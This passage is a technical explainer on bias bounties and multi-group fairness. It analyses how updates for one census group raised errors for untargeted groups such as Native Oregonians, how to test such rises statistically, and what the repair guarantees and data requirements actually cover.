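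Group 20's error rose for a different reason than Oregon's. Group 20 was the last group introduced, so no later update could have harmed it, and its error must have risen with its own update. The new model did better than the old one on the group's members in the validation set but worse on those in the test set. Overlap between groups played no part, and the check accepted a bad model on too little evidence.

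Globus-Harris and colleagues don't say how many of the dotted lines rise, although those lines would be the most useful evidence about untargeted groups. They observe only that later updates changed the errors of other groups, which shows that the groups overlap, and that some groups were "quite impacted" even though the overall improvement was small.

Ninety-five submissions, from 22 teams, used the record of hearing loss to define a group, and all of them selected people without hearing loss. The researchers suspect that students misread the census coding, in which 1 means that a person has the disability and 2 means that they don't, but could not confirm this. These updates did no direct harm to people with hearing loss, because they didn't change that group's predictions. But people with hearing loss, about 2.3 percent of the data, were still subject to every update that targeted the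 whole population or a group defined by another feature.

### Later use of the code and data

The competition's organisers collected all 6,914 submitted pairs of groups and models, a much larger source of evidence than the published plots. A single team that had automated its search submitted 3,137 of these pairs. The organisers propose the collection as a benchmark for other fairness methods. Replaying the twenty accepted updates in order and measuring every submitted group's error after each one would show how often an untargeted group's error rises, and by how much.

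The same collection could test whether a weak starting model protects untargeted groups from rises in error. Besides the shared model, each team had a private model that began as a tree with a single split, and the teams made 896 updates to these private models. If a high starting error does protect untargeted groups, their errors should rise less often in the early rounds of the private models than in the shared model.

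The 2022 code is also public. Its entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, is titled *Bias Bounties* and describes a notebook that trains models for the demographic groups, submits them in random order and plots the results. A new run might not repeat the Oregon case, because the updates for young and middle-aged people might not come third and fourth or might come after the Native group's own update. Many runs in different random orders would be more informative than an exact repeat, because they would show whether the Native group's error usually rises after those two updates. Ecosyste.ms lists two copies of the code by other users and no changes to the original for more than three years.

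The closest published follow-up is by Deng and Hsu, whose twelve datasets also come from Folktables and include New York employment. They repeated each experiment ten times and reported standard errors, whereas Globus-Harris and colleagues showed one run for each order of groups. But Deng and Hsu compared group errors only at the end of the procedure, and their single-state datasets came from New York, California and Florida. No one seems to have published a repeat of the Oregon experiment.

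## Telling a real rise from noise

If the published group sizes are right, the line that rose in the Oregon plot shows the error for about 110 Native people. The error certainly rose for them, but it is less clear whether, or how much, it would rise for the wider group they represent, because another 110 people might have shown a smaller rise or none at all.

### What to fix before measuring

Whether a group's error has risen can depend on which earlier model it is compared with. Suppose the group's error under five successive versions of a model is 40, 28, 24, 31 and 29 percent. The latest error is 2 points lower than the previous one and 11 points lower than the first, but 5 points higher than the lowest.

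Comparing a group's error with its error under the previous version of the model isolates the effect of one update. Comparing it with the first version shows whether the whole process has left the group better off, and comparing it with the best earlier version shows how much accuracy the group has lost and could regain through a repair. The reported rise in Oregon is a change from one round to the next. Because that process began with a very weak model, the Native group's error could have risen in rounds 3 and 4 and still been lower than at the start.

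Whether a group's error rises can also depend on the choice of loss. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a high income for 14 members of a group and a low income for another 14. If an update changes those numbers to 6 and 22, the group's error rate stays the same, but more of its high earners now receive a wrong prediction. An organiser who checks only the error rate will miss this change.

Both models should also make predictions for the same people, ideally people whose records were not used to train the models or to decide which updates to accept.

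### One update and 110 people

Suppose a model is wrong about 28 of the 110 people, an error of 25.5 percent. The standard error of this estimate, its typical distance from the group's true error, is √(0.255 × 0.745 / 110), or about 4 percentage points. An update then makes 12 correct predictions wrong and 4 wrong predictions correct.

| | Right after the update | Wrong after the update | Total |
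|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Wrong before | 4 | 24 | 28 |
| Total | 74 | 36 | 110 |

The group's error rises by 7.3 points, to 32.7 percent. If the two error rates came from separate samples of 110 people each, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.1 points, and a rise of 7.3 points could easily be due to chance.

But both rates come from the same people, and 94 of the 110 had the same result under both models. Those 94 cancel out of the difference, which depends only on the 16 whose results changed. With b people newly wrong and c newly right in a group of n, the paired standard error is

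√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

which comes to about 3.6 points here. Pairing is especially useful for step-by-step correction, because an update changes results only for members who also belong to the target group.

McNemar's test, introduced in 1947, also uses only the people whose results changed. If the update had no effect on the group's true error, each change would be as likely to be a new mistake as a new success, like the toss of a fair coin. In 16 tosses, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is 0.077. This two-sided p-value is above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the rise is not statistically significant under the exact test.

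Two other versions of the test give the same rise a p-value just below the threshold. The asymptotic version compares (b − c)²/(b + c), which is 4 here, with a standard statistical distribution and gives 0.046. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.049. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared the versions in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and preferred both of these to the exact test, which they consider too cautious. When significance depends on the version used, the size of the rise and its standard error are more informative than whether the result is significant.

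An unpaired test can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) found that the ordinary test for a difference between two proportions can often detect differences that do not exist, and advised never using it to compare learning algorithms. Of the five tests he studied, only McNemar's had an acceptable false alarm rate for algorithms that can be run only once.

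McNemar's test treats both models as fixed, so it can help show whether this particular update raised the group's error, but not whether a tree trained on a different sample of young people would also have raised it. Finding that out requires retraining. If an algorithm can be run ten times, Dietterich recommends splitting the data in half five times, each time training on each half and testing on the other, partly because this captures the variation between training sets.

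The calculation also assumes that the 110 people are independent. The census survey samples households, so some of these people may live together and have similar incomes, jobs and prediction errors. If so, the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than 3.6 points.

A larger sample with the same proportions would give much stronger evidence that the rise is real. Among 440 people, 48 would be newly wrong and 16 newly right. The rise would still be 7.3 points, but the exact p-value would be below 0.0001.

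### Many groups and many rounds

The p-value of 0.077 is valid only if we chose the group and the update before looking at the data. Picking the steepest rise from a plot amounts to running many tests and reporting the most striking result.

One of the New York runs had 49 cases in which an untargeted group's error could have changed. If none of the true errors had changed, testing each case at the 5 percent level would produce two or three false alarms on average, and about half of them would look like rises. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 92 percent if the tests were independent. They are not, because the groups overlap and each round uses the same people, but the risk is still high.

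The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 49 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.001. The correction works even when the tests are related, though it can then be stricter than necessary. If results changed for 16 of the 110 people, at least 15 of those 16 would have to be newly wrong to meet the new threshold, a net rise in error of at least 12.7 percentage points.

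The correction makes harm to small groups especially hard to detect. If only five members' results change, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if all five are newly wrong. Meeting the corrected threshold requires at least eleven changed results, even if all are newly wrong. A small group can therefore have a real rise in error that the test cannot confirm, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the group is unharmed.

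The proof for the bias-bounty framework also accounts for repeated checks, which is one reason it requires such a large holdout set. However, it covers only the pairs of groups and models that the organiser's software checks. Nobody submits untargeted groups for checking, so the proof gives no limit on false alarms about them.

Researchers can better check a suspicious rise by using the first dataset only to choose the comparison, then testing it once on new data. For Oregon, they could apply the models from before and after rounds 3 and 4 to Native people in another year's survey. That single test would need no correction for all the lines in the original plots. If the error rose again, chance would be a much less likely explanation, although a change in the population between years could affect the result.

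### When the same data decide which updates pass

Globus-Harris and colleagues plotted the 2022 errors on the same records they had used to accept updates and make repairs, so introduced groups appear to have lower error than they would on new data.

Suppose five versions of a model are equally accurate for a group, and the difference between any two of them on the group's 110 holdout members has a standard error of 3.6 points. By chance, the lowest of the five measured errors will be about 3 points below the true error on average. If an organiser repairs the model by sending the group to the version with the lowest measured error, the plot will show that low figure, but the group's error on new data would be about 3 points higher. In the 2023 competition, where Globus-Harris and colleagues had a separate test set, the errors of two very small groups rose on that set after the groups had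 been introduced.

The same luck affects comparisons with the best earlier version. A sixth version that is as accurate as the first five will still appear about 3 points worse than the best of them. An auditor who uses this baseline should therefore choose the best version on one set of records and measure the rise on another.

The plots are better evidence about untargeted groups, because nobody selects updates for their effect on them, but three smaller biases remain.

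Updates are slightly more likely to be accepted if they happen to do well on the target group's holdout members, including those who also belong to the untargeted group. This tends to hide rises in the untargeted group's error, but the effect should be very small in Oregon. If Native people there have the same mix of ages as everyone else, only about 25 of the roughly 1,000 young people in the holdout set are Native.

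The plots may over-represent rises because they include a group only if its own tree beat the current model on the holdout set. If the group's measured error has drifted upward by chance, the current model is easier to beat, so the group is more likely to appear.

The Oregon case is also the one the researchers chose to mention. Even when an increase is real, the most noticeable of many is likely to look larger than it is, because it stands out partly by chance. New data would probably show a smaller rise.

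### A smaller gap can hide a rise

Fairness audits often report the gap between two groups' error rates instead of the change in each group's error. The gap depends on both groups, so a change in it alone cannot show whether either group's error rose or fell.

| | Group A's error | Group B's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Both groups get worse | 26% | 32% | 6 points |
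| Both groups improve | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

An audit of the gap alone would favour the model that is worse for everyone. The multi-group guarantee limits each group's own error, so a rise here means a rise in that error, whatever happens to the gap. Whether one group bears more of the mistakes is a separate question, which the gap can help answer.

Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, tested how reliably an audit can detect a change in the gap. Their design compares an updated model with a frozen copy of the original. In each reporting period, both make predictions for the same people, none of whose records are used for training or for deciding whether to update. Because the population may change over time, comparing the model with the frozen copy separates the effect of the updates from the effect of new kinds of cases.

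Ceross and Zhu examine two rates separately. The true-positive rate is the share of actual positives that a model identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it wrongly labels positive. For each rate, they calculate

D = average over periods of (|gap under the updated model| − |gap under the frozen model|)

A negative D means that updating reduced the average gap. An audit's result counts as a reduction or an increase only if the whole 95 percent interval lies beyond a margin of half a percentage point. The result can also be that any change is within that margin. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive.

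A 95 percent interval should contain the true value in 95 of every 100 audits. To test this, Ceross and Zhu simulated populations in which they could calculate the true change, then audited each one many times. In one part of the study, they used twenty simulated histories of a model retrained at fixed intervals. They ran 100 audits of each history, with 1,250 people in each of ten periods.

They built the intervals by bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed data and recalculating the estimate. The percentile method takes the middle 95 percent of the recalculated estimates, and the basic method reflects that interval around the original estimate. The third method is the basic method with smaller resamples. The results below are for the true-positive rate.

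| Interval method | Intervals containing the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.20% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.55% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |
| Basic, smaller resamples | 78.55% | 508 | 64 | 1,428 |

The percentile and basic intervals have the same width and use the same data, yet the basic method produced far more conclusions, both right and wrong. Thirteen of its wrong conclusions were that the gap had shrunk. Among audits that reached a conclusion, 3.7 percent were wrong with the percentile method and 10.3 percent with the basic method. An organisation that picked whichever method gave the clearest answer could therefore get less reliable evidence. The ranking of the methods also varied between settings, so these figures do not show that the percentile method is always better.

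The intervals did much worse in one controlled simulation, where the frozen model had no true gap and the updated model had a gap of 5 points. Even if two groups have identical true rates, their measured rates will differ slightly by chance, and taking the absolute value makes every difference a positive gap. With 500 relevant observations from one group and 2,000 from the other in each period, the frozen model's measured gap averaged about 2 points. The updated model's true gap was large enough that chance errors in either direction mostly canceled out. On average, the audit therefore estimated an increase of about 3 points instead of 5.

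Combining ten periods made the estimate more stable but did not remove this bias. Percentile intervals contained the true change in only 12 percent of 2,000 audits. Even so, 58 percent of the audits correctly reported an increase, because an interval around 3 points can miss the true value of 5 and still lie entirely above the half-point margin.

Measuring the change in one group's own error avoids this bias because the calculation has no absolute value. On independent data, the paired difference between any two models chosen in advance is correct on average. Choosing the best earlier version from the same data introduces a similar bias, because random variation makes the lowest of several measured errors too low on average.

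Ceross and Zhu also tested a much more cautious method called projection, which guarantees at least 95 percent coverage under their assumptions. Its intervals contained every true change in the twenty histories, but at the smallest sample size they were so wide that every audit was inconclusive. The simulated histories use logistic regression models retrained as a whole, so the exact coverage figures may not carry over to decision lists corrected one group at a time.

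They recommend that an audit report describe:

- the models, population and periods it compares;
- how the auditor collected the data, with counts for each group and each pair of predictions;
- how the auditor calculated the uncertainty and why the method suits the comparison;
- the margin for a meaningful change, chosen before seeing the results;
- each group's own rates under both models.

They also warn that separate intervals for several comparisons give no joint guarantee, and that an inconclusive audit is not evidence that no problem exists. For step-by-step correction, the most useful addition would be separate counts, after each update, of the people in every group whose predictions became right and those whose predictions became wrong, including groups still waiting for correction. Readers could then calculate the paired standard errors that the published plots lack.

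### Why error rates differ between groups

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's performance separately for each group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that unequal performance is an unreliable sign of unfairness, even with unlimited, representative data. In every setting they analyse, the best possible model can perform better for some groups than for others.

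Groups can differ in error because some contain more hard cases than others. Suppose a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. If most members of one group earn far less than that and many members of another earn close to it, the second group will probably have a higher error. This gap could persist even if the model used the available features perfectly.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check how much of the difference between a model's performance on a group and on the whole population comes from the group's mix of features. An auditor weights people in the whole population so that their mix of features matches the group's, then compares the model's weighted performance with its performance on the group. If the two are equal, the mix of features can account for the difference.

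Performance gaps of the same size could have different causes in two census tasks, where groups were defined by race and ethnicity. In predicting income, features explained much of the gap between groups, and adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions only slightly. In predicting public health insurance coverage, features generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group.

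A poor model can pass the check if it makes equally bad predictions for similar people in every group. Pfohl and colleagues leave for future work the problem of separating errors caused by limited data from those that even the best model would make. That separation may matter most for small groups.

Comparing the same people before and after an update avoids much of this difficulty. The group's mix of easy and hard cases is the same both times, so it cannot explain a rise. An auditor can conclude that the update harmed the group on average without knowing why the group's error differed from another group's before it.

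The sample also has to represent the group. In the earlier worked example, the Native group's error rose by 10 points when young people made up two fifths of the group. If they made up three fifths of the real Native population, the true rise would be 15 points. A larger sample with the same imbalance would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would stay near 10 points.

Ceross and Zhu found that such weighting can reverse the result of an audit. They used census data from 29 states to compare employment predictions for Black and White people under updated and frozen models. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the average gap in false-positive rates by 0.69 points. When they applied the survey's weights, which reflect how many people each record represents, to the same predictions, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points.

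The false-positive rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points with equal weights and 1.06 points with survey weights. With equal weights, an audit that reported only the gap would have shown an improvement even though this rate rose. These figures describe the records in the study and have no uncertainty intervals, so they do not establish a national trend. The 2022 bias-bounty framework also weights every record equally when it estimates group errors. Recalculating the Oregon results with survey weights would show whether the size of the Native group's rise depends on the weighting.

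## What the fairness guarantee promises, and from when

An organiser who finds that an update has harmed a group can return it to an earlier version of the model. The 2022 bias-bounty framework makes these repairs automatically for introduced groups, and Globus-Harris and colleagues prove a limit on how far such a group's error can rise above its previous lowest level. The multi-group guarantee applies only to the final model. It can cover groups that never had an update of their own, but it doesn't limit their errors in earlier versions.

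### How repairs work

The full procedure has the name MonotoneFalsifyAndUpdate. It adds a round of repairs to each ordinary update:

1. A participant submits a group and a model. The software estimates the gain, μΔ, on the holdout set and accepts the pair if the estimate is at least 3ε/4.
2. The software adds the pair to the top of the decision list.
3. It pairs every introduced group with every earlier version of the model and tests each pair as if a participant had submitted it.
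4. If a pair reaches the 3ε/4 threshold, the software adds a repair that sends the group back to that version.
5. Because a repair can harm another introduced group, the software repeats the tests after each one. It publishes the new model when no pair passes.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, suppose ε is 0.005, which makes the threshold 0.00375. The Native group's update comes first and reduces the group's mistakes from 13 to 9 among 50 people, a gain of 0.004. The update for young people then removes 22 mistakes overall but raises the Native group's mistakes from 9 to 15. Sending Native people back to the previous version would remove the six extra mistakes, a gain of 0.006, which is above the threshold, so the software makes the repair. The Native group's error returns from 30 to 18 percent. The error of young people also falls, from 21.7 to 19.7 percent, because the 20 people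 in both groups get better predictions.

Repeating the harmed group's own update would be simpler, but would only restore the error the group had when the group was introduced. Later updates may have lowered that error, as they did for three racial groups in New York.

The printed pseudocode doesn't match this procedure. It compares the earlier versions with the model from before the latest update, so it would miss any harm that update caused. It would find the harm after the next update, but would then repeat the same comparison and add the same repair until it reached the limit on accepted pairs. Globus-Harris and colleagues kept these lines in the conference version, but their written explanation describes the procedure that the proof needs.

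### Pointer decision lists

Every earlier version of the model is a decision list that remains as the lower part of the current one, so a repair can point to the old version instead of copying it. Globus-Harris and colleagues call the result a pointer decision list.

After the repair in the example, the list reads as follows from the top:

- if a person is Native, jump to the third line and continue from there;
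- if a person is young, use the young people's model;
- if a person is Native, use the Native group's model;
- otherwise, use the starting model.

For a young Native person, the repair comes first, so the list uses the Native group's model instead of the young people's model. Without pointers, each repair would add a full copy of an older list, which could contain copies from earlier repairs.

After the repairs in one of the New York runs, every young person got predictions from the tree trained on young people, while members of other groups got theirs from several models. Globus-Harris and colleagues infer that being young mattered more for predicting employment than belonging to any racial group or either sex.

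### Why repairs cannot go on forever

If two groups overlap, a repair for one could harm the other, whose repair could then harm the first. This cannot continue forever, because each repair must pass the same check as any other update, so it lowers the overall error by at least ε/2. Repairs also count towards the limit of 2/ε accepted updates, so with ε = 0.05 the list can contain at most 40 updates.

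The number of tests is much larger. With at most 2/ε groups and 2/ε earlier versions, each accepted update leads to at most 4/ε² tests, or 8/ε³ over the whole process, which is 64,000 for ε = 0.05. But the required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. For 1,000 submissions and a 5 percent chance of failure, repairs raise the requirement from about 5.5 million records to 7.7 million.

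### The limit on an introduced group's error

Theorem 14 in the 2022 paper states the guarantee. If the holdout set is large enough, then with high probability every published model f_t satisfies the following condition for every introduced group g:

L(f_t, g) ≤ (lowest error on g of any earlier version) + ε/μ

To prove the guarantee, suppose an earlier version's error on g were lower than the current model's by more than ε/μ. Then g and that version would form a certificate with a gain of more than ε. The software tests these pairs before it publishes a model, and a large enough holdout set ensures that it accepts every pair with a gain of at least ε. It would therefore already have made this repair.

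Comparing the model with all earlier versions prevents small rises in a group's error from adding up. Suppose a group's tolerance, ε/μ, is 5 percentage points and its lowest error so far is 20 percent. If the software compared each version only with the one before it, the group's error could rise to 24 percent, then 28, then 32. Under Theorem 14, the limit stays at 25 percent however many updates follow, unless the group's error reaches a new low, which lowers the limit by the same amount.

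### When protection starts

The theorem covers a group only after someone has submitted an accepted update for it. Until then, the software doesn't check whether the group did better under an earlier version. The rise in the Native group's error in Oregon is consistent with the theorem because the group still had no accepted update of its own in rounds 3 and 4.

Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they discuss the experiments, but in an appendix to the same paper they claim more than the theorem proves. They list the requirements for a bounty programme, one of which is that correcting one problem should not reduce performance "for any other group", and say that their method meets it. The proof supports that claim only for groups that have been introduced, and only up to the tolerance.

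Even a very large group can remain unprotected. In run A of the New York experiment, white residents made up 70 percent of the people in the data, but the tree for them failed the check, so the software made no repairs for them.

A group can also have no certificate because the model's predictions for it are already as good as the features allow. If an update then makes those predictions worse, the group and the earlier model form a certificate. Someone still has to notice the harm and submit the pair, and the gain has to reach the acceptance threshold.

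The written procedure leaves a small gap when a new group is introduced. Theorem 14 covers the newest group, but the procedure tests only the groups that were on the list before the latest update. If that update triggers no repairs, the software doesn't compare earlier versions for the newest group until the next accepted update. Including the newest group in the tests would close the gap.

### Rises from before a group's introduction

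Once a group is on the list, the comparison includes every earlier version, even those from before the group was added. The software can therefore undo a rise in the group's error that happened before that.

In the worked example, the updates for young and middle-aged people raised the Native group's error from 26 percent to 36 and then to 42. Suppose the group's own update lowers it to 32 percent. The starting model is still 6 points better for the group, so sending the group back to it would gain 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003. With ε = 0.002, this exceeds the threshold of 0.0015, so the software makes the repair and the group's error returns to 26 percent.

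For the 2023 competition, Globus-Harris and colleagues describe a narrower rule. If a group enters the list in round i, the software tracks which version from round i onward has had the lowest error for that group. In the example, that is the version with an error of 32 percent, so the software makes no repair and the group remains 6 points worse off than at the start. The formal statement in the competition paper also covers only the rounds after a group's introduction. The competition's public code would show whether the software followed this description or the 2022 rule.

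In Oregon, if the 2022 software compared the Native group's error with its error under every earlier version and repaired every measured loss, the group's holdout error must have returned to its lowest earlier level, or below it, soon after the group's own update. Under the narrower rule, part of the rise could have remained.

An organiser with a fixed list of groups can look back at earlier versions more easily. Amazon Science says in its description of the 2022 code that the program for adding demographic updates assumes such a list, because this made the plots easier to produce. With the list, the program could record every group's error from the first round. In an open bounty, the organiser may learn about a group only when someone submits it, and then has to run the earlier versions on the group's members. This is possible because the pointer decision list keeps all those versions.

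### Why small groups get weak protection

Like the allowance in the multi-group guarantee, the tolerance ε/μ is larger for smaller groups. With ε = 0.01 and a population of 1,000, any introduced group can have up to ten more mistakes than under the earlier version that was most accurate for it. For the 50 Native people, that would raise the error rate by up to 20 percentage points.

In the original version of the example, the update for young people raised the Native group's error from 26 to 36 percent, an increase of five mistakes. Even if the Native group had already been on the list, a repair would have gained only 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, which is below the acceptance threshold of 0.0075, so the software would have left the rise in place. It would have repaired it only if the group had at least eight extra mistakes, a rise of 16 points.

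A smaller ε would protect small groups better but would also make it easier for updates to pass by chance. When Globus-Harris and colleagues replayed the 2023 competition with other thresholds, a higher threshold produced a less accurate model, and a lower one led to overfitting, where the model picks up chance patterns in the data.

### How much data the theorem needs

For U submissions and a probability δ of failure, Theorem 14 requires a holdout set of at least

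n ≥ 65 · ln[2(U + 8/ε³)/δ] / ε³

records. The Oregon experiment had eleven submissions and a holdout set of about 4,400 people. With a 5 percent chance of failure, the smallest ε that satisfies the formula is about 0.49.

At that value, an update would have to lower the overall error by about 37 percentage points to pass the check, which is possible only if the starting model was wrong about more than a third of the population. Even for white Oregonians, who make up 86 percent of the data, the tolerance would be 57 points. For women and all the smaller groups, it would exceed 100 points, so any error would fall within it. The theorem therefore gives no useful protection at this sample size.

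If an organiser instead wanted a tolerance of 10 points for a group that makes up 2.5 percent of the population, ε would have to be 0.0025. The formula then gives about 99 billion records, roughly twelve times the number of people in the world. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention that adding random noise to the checks could reduce the requirement by a factor of √(1/ε), which is 20 here, but that would still leave about 5 billion records.

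This is partly because the proof allows participants to adapt their submissions to earlier verdicts, and partly because it uses an inequality that does not account for how few people a small group contains. When the software estimates the gain for a group with a weight of 2.5 percent, the other 97.5 percent of the records contribute zero. The inequality treats them as if each could contribute a full mistake in either direction.

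As a result, even for a single pair chosen in advance, the inequality allows an error of 0.041 in the gain estimated on Oregon's holdout set. In the earlier calculation for 110 Native people, the paired standard error was 3.6 points, which corresponds to only 0.0009 in the estimated gain. A proof that accounted for this smaller variation would probably need far less data.

The theorem also assumes that participants learn only whether each submission passed. Neither student event met this condition. In the 2022 class exercise, the software showed students the holdout errors for every submission. In the 2023 competition, participants received a message with the reduction in error after each accepted update to the shared model, and they could see a leaderboard based on validation error. This extra information makes it easier to tailor a submission to the particular people in the holdout set.

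### Why the plotted errors never rise after introduction

Theorem 14 allows a group's error to rise within a tolerance after the group is introduced, and the Oregon dataset is far too small for that tolerance to be useful. Globus-Harris and colleagues nevertheless present their 2022 plots, in which no group's error rises after the group is introduced, as showing what the theorem guarantees.

A simpler explanation for the lines is that the software made its repairs using the same holdout records used for the plots, so it reversed any measured rise in an introduced group's error before the next plotted point.

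### The guarantee on the final model

The multi-group guarantee differs from Theorem 14 in which groups it covers and what it compares them with.

| | Theorem 14 | Multi-group guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Groups covered | Introduced groups | Every group in the searched collection, above any minimum size |
| Standard of comparison | The group's best earlier version | The group's best model in the reference class |
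| Models covered | Every published version after the group's introduction | The final model |

Tosh and Hsu derive the multi-group guarantee from Prepend's stopping rule. Prepend stops once no reference model beats the current model on any listed group by at least that group's tolerance, so the final model meets the guarantee on the training data by definition. This holds regardless of the order of the updates, whether a group's error rose along the way, and whether the group ever had its own update.

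An open bounty has no fixed collection to search, so the guarantee covers only the pairs that participants have tested against the final model. The 2022 demographic experiments also fell short of a full search, because the researchers tried only one tree per group, once. If the tree passed, the repairs kept the group's holdout error at or below the tree's, but if it failed, a later update could still have made the model worse than the tree. To obtain the guarantee for these trees, the researchers would have had to keep resubmitting the failed ones until none passed.

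The multi-group guarantee can also let a group lose accuracy it gained during the process. In the earlier example with overlapping groups A and B, the combined model had an error of 1/6 on B, while the best reference model had 1/3. A final model with an error of 1/3 on B would still satisfy the guarantee. If B were an introduced group, Theorem 14 would instead limit the final model's error on B to 1/6 plus the tolerance.

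The final guarantee can require much less data when the list of groups and models is short. Suppose there are eleven groups and twelve reference models, all fixed before anyone sees the data, and one group makes up 2.5 percent of the population. Tosh and Hsu's bound for short lists requires about 160 million records for a tolerance of 10 points for that group, if half the tolerance covers the stopping rule and half covers sampling error. This is far more than the Oregon survey contains, but a small fraction of the 99 billion that Theorem 14 requires for the same tolerance.

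### A limit on the net rise

If the starting model f₀ belongs to the reference class, the multi-group guarantee also limits how much worse off a group can be at the end than at the start. The best reference model for a group g has an error no higher than that of f₀. Writing f_T for the final model and ε(g) for the group's tolerance gives

L(f_T, g) ≤ (lowest error on g in the reference class) + ε(g) ≤ L(f₀, g) + ε(g)

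If the starting model belongs to the reference class, no listed group's final error can exceed its starting error by more than the group's tolerance. Prepend always meets this condition because it starts with the reference model that has the lowest overall error on the training data. ListUpdate can start with any model, but an organiser who uses a fixed reference class can add the starting model to it, which barely changes the amount of data required.

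Suppose the Native group in the worked example has a tolerance of 4 points. The updates for young and middle-aged people raise its error from 26 to 42 percent. Prepend cannot stop there, because the starting model is 16 points better for the group. It has to continue until the group's error is below 30 percent. A large rise also makes the group more likely to be the next target, because Prepend chooses the pair whose improvement most exceeds the tolerance.

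But the bound does not limit how high the group's error can go before the process ends, or how long it can stay elevated. For a group with a weight of 0.05 and a tolerance of 4 points, an update lowers the overall error by at least 0.002. If that is the smallest gain for any listed group and the starting error is 0.28, the process could take up to 140 updates. If the model is already in service, people in the group could spend much of that time receiving worse predictions than they did at the start.

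## Ways to limit rises in groups not yet targeted

### Registering groups at the start

An organiser could list the groups to monitor before the first update and have the software compare every new version of the model with the earlier ones on each listed group. In the 2022 framework, repairs for a group start only after an update for that group has been accepted, so someone first has to build a better model for it. The organiser could list a group without having such a model.

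The existing check could handle registered groups, because the old model is itself a certificate against the new one. Suppose an update replaces f with f′ and raises the error of a monitored group U with weight μ. On U, the old model now beats the new one by

Δ = L(f′, U) − L(f, U) > 0

The pair (U, f) is therefore a certificate with a gain of μΔ, and accepting it returns U's members to f. Globus-Harris and colleagues use this fact to prove Theorem 14 for introduced groups, but it holds for any group the software can recognise.

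Registering groups requires more tests but not much more data. Extending the proof to m registered groups adds at most 4m/ε² tests over the whole process. For 1,000 submissions, ε = 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of failure, the required holdout set grows from 7.7 million records to 7.8 million with eleven registered groups, and to 9.4 million with 1,000 groups.

As with introduced groups, the acceptance threshold leaves many error increases in small groups unrepaired. Registration also only preserves a group's existing accuracy. If the starting model performs badly on a group, someone still has to find a better model for that group.

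### Vetoes and partial updates

A stricter organiser could reject any update that harms a monitored group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) states a similar rule for fairness methods in general, that no group's error may exceed its error under the baseline model. If the baseline is the starting model, a group whose error has fallen from 40 to 24 percent could return to 40 without breaking the rule. Rejecting any update that raises a monitored group's error above its lowest earlier level would prevent this.

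Vetoes can block large improvements for other people. In a milder version of the worked example, the update for young people removes 28 mistakes among the 280 who are not Native and adds one among the 20 who are.

| Decision | Mistakes among young people who are not Native | Mistakes among Native people | Total mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the update | 84 | 13 | 0 |
| Accept it in full | 56 | 14 | 27 |
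| Apply it only outside the overlap | 56 | 13 | 28 |

Vetoing the update prevents one mistake but gives up a reduction of 27 mistakes. Applying the update only outside the overlap prevents the same mistake and keeps all the other gains. This gives the same predictions as accepting the update and then repairing the Native group, but it doesn't require a repair threshold.

When an update harms a monitored group, leaving out that group's overlap with the target group always increases the total gain, because the new model makes more mistakes in the overlap than the old one. It also leaves the target group with a lower error than the full update would. Rejecting the update entirely could leave the target group's error far above that of the best reference model, which would prevent the final model from meeting the multi-group guarantee.

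With several monitored groups, the organiser has to repeat the check after each exclusion. Suppose the new model removes two mistakes among young Native women but adds three among young Native men and one among other young women. The full update then removes one mistake among women. If the organiser excludes Native people, women lose those two corrections and end up with one more mistake than under the old model. Excluding women as well fixes this and increases the total reduction in mistakes from 28 to 29. But young Native women then keep the old model, even though the new one would have helped them.

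Random variation in measured error makes vetoes harder to use. Suppose an update changes predictions in ten separate groups without changing any group's true error. Ignoring ties, each group has an even chance of a measured rise, so a veto on any measured rise would block the update about 99.9 percent of the time. A veto that required statistically clear evidence of harm would avoid most of these false alarms but let through many real rises in small groups.

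The organiser also needs a rule for unclear results, which are common when a group is small. Blocking every unclear update could stop nearly all progress, but accepting them all would leave small groups with little protection.

### Nested groups and MGL-Tree

Deng and Hsu study nested groups that form a tree, with everyone at the top and no partial overlaps. Their algorithm, MGL-Tree, visits the groups breadth-first, finishing each level before starting the next.

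It starts with the reference model that has the lowest training error over everyone. At each later group g, it does the following:

1. It finds the reference model with the lowest training error on g's members.
2. It compares that model with the one g has inherited from its parent group.
3. If the group's own model is better by at least a margin ε(g), the group adopts it. Otherwise, the group keeps the inherited model.

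This order ensures that an update never raises the training error of a group the algorithm has already visited. Each visited group either contains g, and so gets all of g's improvement, or shares no members with g, so its predictions don't change. The margin is also large enough to cover sampling error in both models, so with high probability the true errors of visited groups don't rise either.

For a fixed list of reference models, the margin is

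ε(g) = 18 · √{[2 ln(number of groups × number of models) + ln(8/δ)] / n_g}

where n_g is the number of training examples from g and δ is the chance of failure. With 54 groups, 1,000 models and a 5 percent chance of failure, the margin exceeds 1 for any group with fewer than about 8,700 examples, so such a group could never adopt its own model.

Deng and Hsu tested MGL-Tree and Prepend on their twelve census datasets with six types of model, from logistic regression to large collections of trees. They measured errors on the 20 percent of records held out of training. The group trees contained between 54 and 450 groups. In their summary of results, they report that MGL-Tree did as well as Prepend or better on every group, but in the detailed discussion they write "almost all groups".

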